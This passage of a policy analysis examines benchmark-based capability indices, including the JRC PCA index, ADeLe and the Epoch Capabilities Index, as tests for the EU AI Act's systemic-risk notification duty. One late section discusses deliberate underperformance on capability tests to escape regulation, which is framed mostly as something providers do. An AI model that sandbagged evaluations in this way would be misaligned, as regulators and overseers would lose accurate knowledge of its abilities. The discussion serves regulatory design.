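- HumanEval: short programming tasks
- SWE-Bench-verified: bugs in real software, which the model has to fix as an agent
- MLE-Bench: machine-learning engineering projects, also for agents

Their worked example uses only the first four, which they ran on 33 models available by February 2025.

Scores on some benchmarks vary much more than on others, so the researchers first standardise them. For each benchmark, they subtract the average score of the 33 models, m, from a model's score, x, and divide by a measure of how spread out the scores are, s:

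z = (x − m) / s

They then choose weights for the four standardised scores with principal component analysis (PCA). In a class of pupils with marks in four subjects, for example, those who are good at mathematics tend to be good at physics too, so a single number can capture much of the difference between pupils. PCA finds the weighted sum of the four marks that spreads the pupils out the most, which is called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

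In the JRC example, the first component explains 69% of the variation between models, the second 18% and the third 6%. If scores on the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, each component would explain about 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability, which seems reasonable. But the index leaves out almost a third of the variation, so a model that is unusually good at one thing could get an unremarkable score.

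The four weights came out almost equal. After folding in the averages and spreads, the researchers get a formula that works directly on raw scores between 0 and 1:

Index = 2.60x₁ + 3.27x₂ + 2.30x₃ + 1.98x₄ − 5.25

Here x₁ is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, x₂ on GPQA-diamond, x₃ on MATH-level-5 and x₄ on HumanEval.

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because its scores varied least, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points compared with about 24 for HumanEval. The constant at the end sets the average of the 33 models to zero.

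The last step is to set the cutoff at the index value of a reference model. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a value of 0.99.

### The formula applied to two models

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, were both leading open-weight models when they came out. Their scores in the JRC table, with GPT-4o's for comparison, were:

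| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.735 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.551 | 0.359 | 0.439 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.662 | 0.452 | 0.476 |
| HumanEval | 0.884 | 0.829 | 0.902 |

For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives

(2.60 × 0.763) + (3.27 × 0.551) + (2.30 × 0.662) + (1.98 × 0.884) − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

and for Llama 3.1 405B

(2.60 × 0.732) + (3.27 × 0.359) + (2.30 × 0.452) + (1.98 × 0.829) − 5.25 ≈ 0.51

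DeepSeek-V3 is well above GPT-4o's line and Llama is well below it. Science and mathematics account for about 85% of the gap between them.

Hobbhahn and colleagues list slightly higher values, 1.83 and 0.52, because they used unrounded weights. The rounding doesn't matter for these two models, but with rounded weights GPT-4o scores 0.98, just under the cutoff that GPT-4o defines, so a regulator would have to publish the weights to more decimal places.

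### Where the index and compute disagree

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, puts the training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, pre-training took

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek would have had to use twice as much compute again on post-training to reach the threshold. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, according to Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*. So DeepSeek's model has the higher index but used less than a tenth of the compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model also beat Meta's on most benchmarks.

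Other models in the JRC table show the same mismatch. The compute figures below, apart from DeepSeek-V3's, are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Index | At or above GPT-4o's line? | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 3.11 | Yes | No estimate | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | Yes | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | Yes | 7.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.94 | No | 2.1 × 10^25 | Probably |
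| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | No | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.02 | No | 7.9 × 10^24 | No |

The Mistral estimate relies partly on a benchmark score and is for the July 2024 version, whereas the JRC researchers tested the November update. For several other models, including GPT-4o, Epoch AI inferred compute mainly from benchmarks, so comparing those estimates with an index built from benchmarks would be circular. The best evidence of disagreement therefore comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B with Llama 3.1 405B, because their developers published enough to calculate the compute.

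Eight of the 33 models scored higher than GPT-4o. At least four of them were probably below the compute threshold: o3-mini, o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. If the Commission had used this index in early 2025 with GPT-4o's score as the cutoff, and if the duty to notify depends on capability, the providers of all four would have had to notify it. Meta could also have cited the low score of Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the compute threshold, to argue under Article 52(2) that the model wasn't among the most advanced.

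### Who counts as most advanced depends on the reference model

Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of GPT-4o as the reference model was arbitrary. With GPT-4o, nine of the 33 models reach the cutoff, including GPT-4o itself. With o1-preview, which scored 2.79, only two do, and DeepSeek-V3 falls short by almost a full point. By July 2025, the researchers thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference.

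They leave the enforcement authority to decide where to draw the line, and say it should weigh legal, policy and risk considerations. Their only guidance is that the line should fall between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest. The authority must already know which models are in the most advanced group to apply this guidance. PCA can rank models, but it can't show where that group ends.

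Even so, the index would settle two questions that Article 3(64) leaves open. It would fix how different skills are combined, and it would define a match as a score at least as high as the reference model's. A provider might disagree with either choice, but both would be explicit.

### A shorter test for weaker models

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in steps. Models that score below a threshold on MMLU-Pro, illustratively 65%, are excluded first. The rest are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and those that do badly are also excluded. Only the remaining models are tested on the full basket of benchmarks, including the expensive agent tests.

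Fourteen of the 33 models reach 65% on MMLU-Pro. The next step excludes models that score "lower than 40% and 45% respectively" on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, but it's unclear whether a model must miss both thresholds or only one. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% and 45.2%, so it is excluded only if missing one is enough.

The answer affects only the cost for Llama, whose index is too low anyway, but it could decide the result for another model. A model that scores 76% on MMLU-Pro, 39% on GPQA-diamond, 56% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval would have an index of about 1.07, above GPT-4o's line, but the stricter version would rule it out before its index was calculated. The version that requires both failures is safer, since the early steps are supposed to save money on models that are clearly too weak.

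Averaging the scores is a simpler alternative to PCA, and in the JRC data it makes almost no difference. GPT-4o averages 63.8%, DeepSeek-V3 71.5% and Llama 3.1 405B 59.3%, and the same eight models score above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging if the authority wants a measure that a wide audience can understand. It seems the better choice for a legal test, because anyone can check an average and the weights wouldn't depend on which other models are in the table.

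### How stable are the rankings?

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether the ranking changed when they altered the data. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of models and equals 1 if all the pairs stay in the same order. The 33 models form 528 pairs.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points in each score | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
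| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

A tau of 0.91 means about 23 of the 528 pairs reversed order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, although they call their tests preliminary.

The tests don't quite address the legal question, though. It is obvious without a formula that o3-mini is better than Llama 2, and most of the 528 pairs are about as easy to rank. A provider needs to know whether its model is above or below a particular cutoff, so a few ranking swaps near that cutoff matter more than a hundred elsewhere. Mistral Large 2 was only 0.05 below GPT-4o, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have brought it level.

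The data also have problems. The researchers filled in a few missing scores statistically, and one DeepSeek-R1 run failed. Their table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly ahead of o1-preview, which can't be right. Because the weights come from the same table, an error in one model's score can slightly change every other model's index. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the example as a proof of concept and say that a real version would need much more rigour.

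### What a provider would have to run

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator prescribe the settings if providers test their own models. On the four question sets, the model gets no worked examples and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, is set to 1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro once and averages three runs of each of the others. For the agent tests, it gives the model a command line, a Python tool and a file-editing tool. The regulator could also distribute ready-made tests in Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

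The researchers suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run through a public interface and take one skilled person no more than three days to set up and run. For SWE-Bench-verified, they would therefore use 50 of the 500 tasks. At those limits, six benchmarks would cost a provider up to $6,000 and take up to 18 working days. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* estimates that the chip time for training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.5 million, so cost would be a weak reason for not testing.

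Every six months, the regulator would review the benchmarks, the line and the instructions. Because the line would normally rise, a provider could usually stop worrying about a model that had once scored below it. But if the benchmarks changed, the same model might do better, for example if it was mediocre at science questions but excellent at agent work.

### A basket for 2026

The scores in the JRC table are out of date. o3-mini had already reached 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval in early 2025, and a model that answered everything correctly would get an index of only 4.90. Today's leading models would probably all score near that maximum, so a new set of benchmarks would need harder tests, more agent tasks, a reference model from the current leading group, and token limits high enough for models that reason at length.

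The selection rules make this difficult. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years. A new benchmark takes time to collect 100 citations, so it may be almost too easy to be useful by the time it qualifies. Tests that are hard for the best models increasingly consist of long tasks, which cost more to run than short-answer questions. A regulator that kept the $1,000 limit might have to choose between a handful of hard tasks and many easy ones.

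Providers can run a benchmark themselves only if they have the questions, but published questions tend to end up in training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest an interface through which providers could test their models on hidden questions. The regulator would then be responsible for part of the testing and would have to build and maintain the interface, though this is probably worth it.

Finally, the weights require a new table in which every model has a score on every benchmark. At $1,000 per test, running six benchmarks on 33 models would cost up to $198,000 for each update. The Commission could afford that, but a small provider working alone could not.

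### Measuring questions instead of models

The JRC index depends on which models are in the table. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by measuring how demanding each question is. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), uses 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's thoughts. Each scale starts at 0, and its written descriptions end at "5 or above". A language model uses those descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A puzzle about what someone wrongly believes might get a 4 for understanding other people and a 0 for arithmetic.

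A provider then runs its model on the questions and groups the results by level. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The calculation for each level leaves out questions that are more demanding on any other scale, so that other difficulties don't interfere. The provider gets a profile of 18 numbers without having to test a rival model.

The profile would be especially informative for models below the compute threshold. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning improves when a model writes out long chains of thought. A small model distilled from a strong reasoner may therefore match the leading models in logic but know much less, a difference that the profile shows and an average hides.

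For the JRC, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, proposed ADeLe for a different legal question, whether a model is general-purpose at all. They averaged scores from four broad areas, including attention and reasoning:

| Model | Average level |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 |
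| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 |

Even the 14-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Training its base model took at most about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP if Alibaba used all 18 trillion tokens of its dataset. But the four areas don't include factual knowledge, so the comparison favours small reasoning models.

Burden and colleagues would also like each level to reflect the share of people who could answer its questions, with one person in a thousand at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 5. They would extrapolate the top levels from easier questions, because checking those levels directly would take far too many volunteers.

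To use ADeLe for Article 51(1)(a), the Commission would still need a reference model, because the Act compares models with each other rather than with a fixed scale. It could set the threshold at that model's average, or at its level on most of the scales. It would also need harder questions, since o1, a model from 2024, already exceeds the highest level the rubrics describe. The provider would have to run thousands of questions (a shorter version exists) and keep each result as well as the totals. That is more work than running the four JRC question sets but probably less than running a serious set of agent tests.

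### Public capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the source of the index scores for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, combines 41 benchmarks. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners sometimes have to compare pupils who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the available scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

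The formula also implies that the same gap in index points can mean a large or a fairly small difference in scores, depending on the test. Kimi K2.5 (148) and GPT-5.2 (154), for example, are six points apart. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles for which D is 145.4 and α is 0.21, the formula predicts a score of about 63% for a model at 148 and 86% for one at 154. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with the same difficulty but an α of 0.08, it predicts 55% and 67%.

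This method has two practical advantages over the JRC index. It doesn't require every model to be tested on the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI can replace old benchmarks without starting a new scale. It also gives a 90% range for every score except the two fixed ones. A regulator could use that range to define a match, for example by treating a model as a match if its range overlaps the reference model's.

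A provider would need results on at least four benchmarks where its model scores between 10% and 90%, along with Epoch AI's estimates of their difficulty or enough data to make its own. Large developers can evidently do this in-house. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how Anthropic applied the method to internal and external benchmarks when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. A small provider would more likely have to wait for Epoch AI to test its model. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI says its coverage of smaller models is "spottier" because it prioritises the frontier. Epoch AI also has no duty to test a model before a legal deadline.

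Like the JRC index, the Epoch Capabilities Index reduces a model's benchmark results to a single number. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a single scale of difficulty can't represent benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI models, and it uses four skills instead. This is a fair objection to putting people and models on the same scale. It matters less for comparing models with each other, although two models with the same index can still be good at quite different things.

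### Tests for dangerous capabilities

None of these measures directly shows whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power station. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a companion study for the JRC, Vanschoren (2025) argues that a model can be dangerous without being among the best overall. He proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines tests of general capability with tests for specific harms.

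All models would first take a cheap test of general capability and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a set level, and those meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take detailed tests in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the general test would screen out many of the models that the detailed tests are supposed to find. Because the first round doesn't cover biology, a model with a mediocre general score but skill at designing pathogens would skip the detailed tests unless it was meant for a sensitive use. Giving every model a short biology and cybersecurity test would fix this, but it would make the first round more expensive.

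Vanschoren also considers the available tests uneven, with those for cybersecurity fairly mature and those for manipulation and loss of control at an early stage. For loss of control, he cites the time-horizon measure from METR, a non-profit evaluator. It estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability, based on the time a skilled person would need. The measure indicates how much a model can do unsupervised, but not whether it would resist control.

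Some safety benchmarks, such as AILuminate from the industry consortium MLCommons, test whether a model complies with harmful requests. Many models fail AILuminate more than 10% of the time. A provider can improve that score by training the model to refuse, without making it less capable. Safeguards don't exempt a model, so a test for classification would have to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can often train the refusals away.

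This approach would be the hardest of these for a small provider, which would need biologists and security specialists, a version of the model without its safeguards, and secure handling of the results. In February 2026, the AI Office and the JRC published a paper in *Science* on how to learn about risks from evaluations without imposing an excessive burden, as Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) reports.

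Dangerous-capability tests are also poorly suited to Article 51(1)(a), because they measure whether a model may be harmful rather than whether it matches the most advanced models. They are more useful for designation, because Annex XIII lets the Commission consider benchmarks and evaluations of a model's capabilities.

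## How reliable are a provider's own test results?

Small errors in a provider's test results usually don't matter, because most models are far above or far below any sensible line. Near the line, they decide the result. Take the four-benchmark index that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, with GPT-4o's value of 0.99 as the cutoff. If a model's score on every benchmark changes by two percentage points, its index changes by

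0.02 × (2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98) ≈ 0.20

A drop of that size would take Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from 1.11 to 0.91, below the line, and a rise of the same size would take Mistral Large 2 from 0.94 to 1.14, above it. Errors of two points are common, and a badly run test can be off by more than sixty points.

### Luck with the questions

A model that could answer 45% of all the science questions an examiner might write won't get exactly 45% on a particular test. For a score p on n questions, the typical size of this deviation, called the standard error, is

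√(p × (1 − p) / n)

GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions, and Qwen2.5-72B got 44.9% of them right, so the standard error of its score is about 3.5 percentage points. The benchmark has a weight of 3.27 in the index, so an error of that size moves the index by 0.12, which is Qwen's entire margin over GPT-4o. The other three benchmarks add further error.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model tests, recommends comparing two models question by question, which gives a more precise result. Qwen beat GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond by about two questions, or one percentage point. If a provider treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of that gap is 5.0 points. If the models disagreed on only 50 of the 198 questions, comparing them question by question would reduce it to 3.6 points. That is still far too large for a one-point lead to show that Qwen is better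 at science. A provider needs the reference model's answer to every question to make this comparison, so a regulator that picked a reference model should publish those answers.

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions, because repeating a test averages out only the variation in the answers. The variation between runs is often small. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs of every benchmark for an Arabic-language model. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but one 100-question test varied by up to 4.2 points. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored about 91% on 50 computer-use tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points over five runs. By the formula above, a different set of 50 tasks would typically have changed the score by about four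 points.

How much of this error counts depends on whether the rule covers accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on the wider pool of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the two and notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider pool. If the Commission published a list of tests and a passing score, only the fixed set would matter, and a provider could make its error very small by repeating the tests. But Article 3(64) refers to capabilities, which aren't limited to 198 questions, so without an official list the full 3.5-point error counts.

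### Why a stable ranking can still misclassify a model

When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points to every score, their ranking hardly changed. But the same noise gives each model's index a standard deviation of about 0.13. The table shows the effect on the three models closest to the line, assuming that the published values are correct, the errors are independent and the line stays fixed.

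| Model | Index | Distance from the line | Chance of landing on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | +0.12 | 19% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.94 | −0.05 | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | −0.20 | 7% |

Mistral has about a one-in-three chance of being placed on the wrong side of the cutoff, even though the overall ranking barely changes. The researchers called 2.5 points a big perturbation, but it is smaller than the sampling error on GPQA-diamond alone. The cutoff itself can also be wrong, since any error in GPT-4o's scores shifts it for every provider.

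One remedy is to allow a test result to be undecided. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested whether the best model knows Australian clinical rules well enough to clear a 95% threshold. A model passes only if its whole confidence interval (the range of plausible true scores) is above the threshold, and fails only if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is undecided and the test needs more questions. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so its result was undecided. With at most 137 scored questions per model, the test couldn't distinguish it from a model that scored ten points lower.

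A provider with two weeks to notify can't wait for someone to write more test questions, so a rule with this third outcome would need a default. For an individual provider, notifying unnecessarily is a less serious mistake than failing to notify. But if every provider whose interval touched the line had to notify, the duty would cover many models that don't match the most advanced ones.

### A test can hide what a model can do

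Elicitation, meaning the choice of prompts, tools, token limits and settings, can affect a test result far more than luck does. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, DeepSeek-R1 has an index of −2.66, which is third from the bottom and below a small Llama model from 2023. They explain that it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. It scored 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing among the four options would get about 25%.

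When Epoch AI ran the same benchmark, R1 scored 71.7%, almost exactly what DeepSeek had reported. If R1 had got that score and only matched DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, on the other three benchmarks, its index would have been 2.35, the fourth highest in the table. One bad setting therefore lowered its index by about five points, more than forty times Qwen's margin. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, probably had a similar problem, since it got 80.5% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other tests.

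The test instructions that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose cover the prompting style, the temperature and the number of runs, but not the token limit. A provider could therefore follow them exactly and still repeat the mistake. The mistake is especially likely to affect models below the compute threshold, because many of them make up for less training by reasoning at length. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained with about half the threshold compute, needs a limit of more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-diamond.

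Many models also let the user choose how much effort to spend on reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that increasing this effort raised the model's score from 25.3% to 65.6% on a set of very hard competition problems, but made little difference on GPQA-diamond, which was already nearly too easy for the model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 runs. A provider therefore has to test several settings, and a regulator has to decide whether the reference model should be tested the same way.

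### The software around an agent

Scores on agent tests also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, which is in the JRC basket, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

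Hobbhahn and colleagues don't think providers need the best scaffold, because the index only has to find differences between models. That would be right if a better scaffold helped every model equally. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tested something close to this by measuring how closely model rankings agree when the scaffold changes, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The result was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test. The second figure is very uncertain, with a range from almost zero to 0.58, but even 0.58 would be poor for a legal test.

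*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), however, tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Scaffolds may matter less for some combinations of models and tasks, but a provider can't know in advance whether this applies to its own model. It would have to test the model in at least two scaffolds and report the result for each.

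### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. It raises the score without making the model more capable, so a provider could notify the Commission about a model that isn't among the most capable.

The coding benchmark in the JRC basket has this problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which three models from different companies could all recall details of at least some of the benchmark's tasks, such as the original programmer's fix. This can happen without deliberate cheating because the tasks come from public software projects, which many developers use as training data.

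Of the 500 tasks, OpenAI also reviewed 138 that its o3 model often failed, and found that at least 59% of those were faulty. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example because the code didn't use a function name that wasn't in the task description. With about 82 faulty tasks, a model that hadn't seen the tasks in training might not score much above 84%. A contaminated model can score higher because it has memorized details that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

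The reference model may have seen the questions too. If both models benefited equally, the comparison would still be fair, but nobody can check that from the scores. Hidden questions are a better solution, although a provider can't run a test on them itself. Epstein keeps 112 of the 142 clinical questions private. NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on withheld data, but its first tasks cover only image analysis.

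### Tests that become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. On a 198-question test, a model scoring 97% answers four more questions correctly than one scoring 95%. The standard error of each score is more than a percentage point, and a few errors in the answer key could account for the whole gap.

In February 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered the GPQA-diamond benchmark clearly not saturated, and the best model in their table scored 71.7% on it. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* listed it among the benchmarks already saturated. A cutoff that only the best model reached in early 2025 would have been of little use by then.

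Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, which is too late. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI stopped using it, so their rule would have kept the benchmark in the basket. They suggest lowering the maximum to allow for faulty tasks, but even if the regulator lowered it to 84%, the best score would still be about three points short. A better rule would be to retire a benchmark when its errors are larger than the differences between the leading models.

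### A low score for the regulator and a high one for customers

The errors discussed so far are unintentional, but a provider may also want a low score. If its model is classed as posing systemic risk, the provider takes on extra duties, and an open-source provider loses its exemptions. The same company will usually want to advertise a high score. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a provider could lower its score, by making the model worse at the benchmarks or by testing it half-heartedly, and offer three replies.

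The first is reputation, since customers look at these benchmarks and a poor score makes a provider's model look weak. This works if the provider has to report the same figure to the regulator that it advertises. If the regulator keeps its figure confidential, the provider can advertise the result from its best scaffold and report one from a basic scaffold, and both can be true. A regulator could largely prevent this by requiring providers to submit every score they publish and explain any differences.

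Epoch AI compared the GPQA-diamond scores of eight leading models, nearly all of them reported by their developers, with its own results and found no significant differences. That is reassuring about advertised scores, which companies are tempted to exaggerate, but it isn't evidence about scores a company would want to keep low. The check was also fairly weak, since for Llama 4 Maverick only a discrepancy of more than about 5.5 points would have counted as significant. That is equivalent to 0.18 on the index, which is more than Qwen's whole margin.

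The second reply is a ban on training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations. The ban is worth having, but it covers only deliberate training, and OpenAI's audit shows how easily models can be trained on test questions by accident. It also doesn't stop a provider from making little effort to bring out a model's abilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that this is easier in agent tests, where results depend heavily on the software.

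Their last reply is that the regulator's result should take precedence if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the methods the provider said it used. This is the most convincing of the three, because a provider that expects a retest has little to gain from a poor first attempt. But the condition is too narrow, because the provider's score would stand if the provider openly used a weak method and the regulator did better with a good one. Under the Act, what matters is what a model can do, so the better result should count either way, as long as the reference model was tested equally well.

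A retest also requires someone to know that the model is worth testing. Open-weight models are easy to check, since anyone can download them, test them and publish the results. A closed model from a little-known company may get no outside test unless the Commission uses its powers to evaluate it.

### What the popular benchmarks leave out

Even an accurate, honest score covers only what the questions test. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show they meet their AI Act duties. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each question, after checking its labels against those of experts on a sample of 597 questions.

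| Capability in the Code of Practice | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Handling several kinds of data, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

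Even the largest figure is misleading, because most of those questions only describe something visual in words. The method classified far more questions as being about tendencies, especially the tendency to make things up. It put most factual questions in that last category because it treats a wrong answer as a hallucination.

The exact counts deserve little weight. The total for MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, is 115,700 questions, which seems to include nearly 100,000 practice questions that aren't part of the test. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, and none of the four benchmarks in the JRC example is among their six. The counts of zero are more reliable, since nobody would expect a general-knowledge quiz to test whether a model can copy itself. Specialised tests exist for some of these capabilities, although Vanschoren describes safety benchmarks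 in general as still in development.

Because of these gaps, a provider can't treat a low score on a general index as evidence that its model is safe. The gaps don't make the index unsuitable for Article 51(1)(a), where the test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones.

### What outside evaluators can add

An outside evaluator has less reason to want a low score, can keep its questions private and may notice mistakes that the provider missed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives such evaluators detailed advice on behalf of ten members, including the EU. It recommends reading the model's full answers, especially the failed ones, and investigating large differences from the developer's published scores. Either step would have revealed the DeepSeek-R1 failure.

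The guidance also recommends splitting a benchmark, so that the evaluator adjusts prompts and settings on one part and takes the final score from another. It suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score as a starting point. On GPQA-diamond that leaves 40 to 59 questions, and the standard error for a model like Qwen2.5-72B rises from 3.5 points to about seven. Unless evaluators have a larger set of questions, they can therefore reduce the risk of poor elicitation only by accepting more random error in the final score.

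Outside evaluators also make mistakes that a provider can avoid by running its own model. They often reach open-weight models through hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that some of these companies returned empty or cut-off answers, while one ignored the setting for reasoning effort. The companies did noticeably worse with a newer model than with established ones, so an outside test is least reliable just after release, when a provider would be deciding whether to notify. If the provider's and evaluator's results differ, the regulator needs both sets of logs to find out why.

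The Code of Practice sets standards for testing models with systemic risk, including that others can reproduce the results. A provider still working out whether its model belongs in that class has no equivalent standard to follow.

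## Is the duty definite enough to enforce?

If the duty to notify depends on capability, it is probably too vague currently for the Commission to fine a provider in a close case. To enforce it, the Commission would need a standard that the provider could have known in advance, an accepted way of measuring a model against that standard, and a date on which the breach began. The compute threshold provides all three. The Commission has published neither a reference model nor a test for capability, and without them it can't establish when a breach began.

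Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers model evaluations and fines, periods under the Act start on the working day after the event that triggers them. The regulation leaves open whether that event is the end of training, the first test that shows a match, or the release.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so every company with a turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million maximum. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, that is 30% of a year's turnover.

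When small companies break the Act's rules on AI systems, their fines are capped at the lower of two limits. The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extend this to somewhat larger firms. Article 101, which covers fines for general-purpose models, has no such concession, but it does require the Commission to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and to consider the gravity and duration of the breach.

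The Commission's Implementing Regulation lets it ask for a model's weights, its source code and any access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also have the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do. A provider therefore couldn't easily hide a model's abilities by giving evaluators a limited interface.

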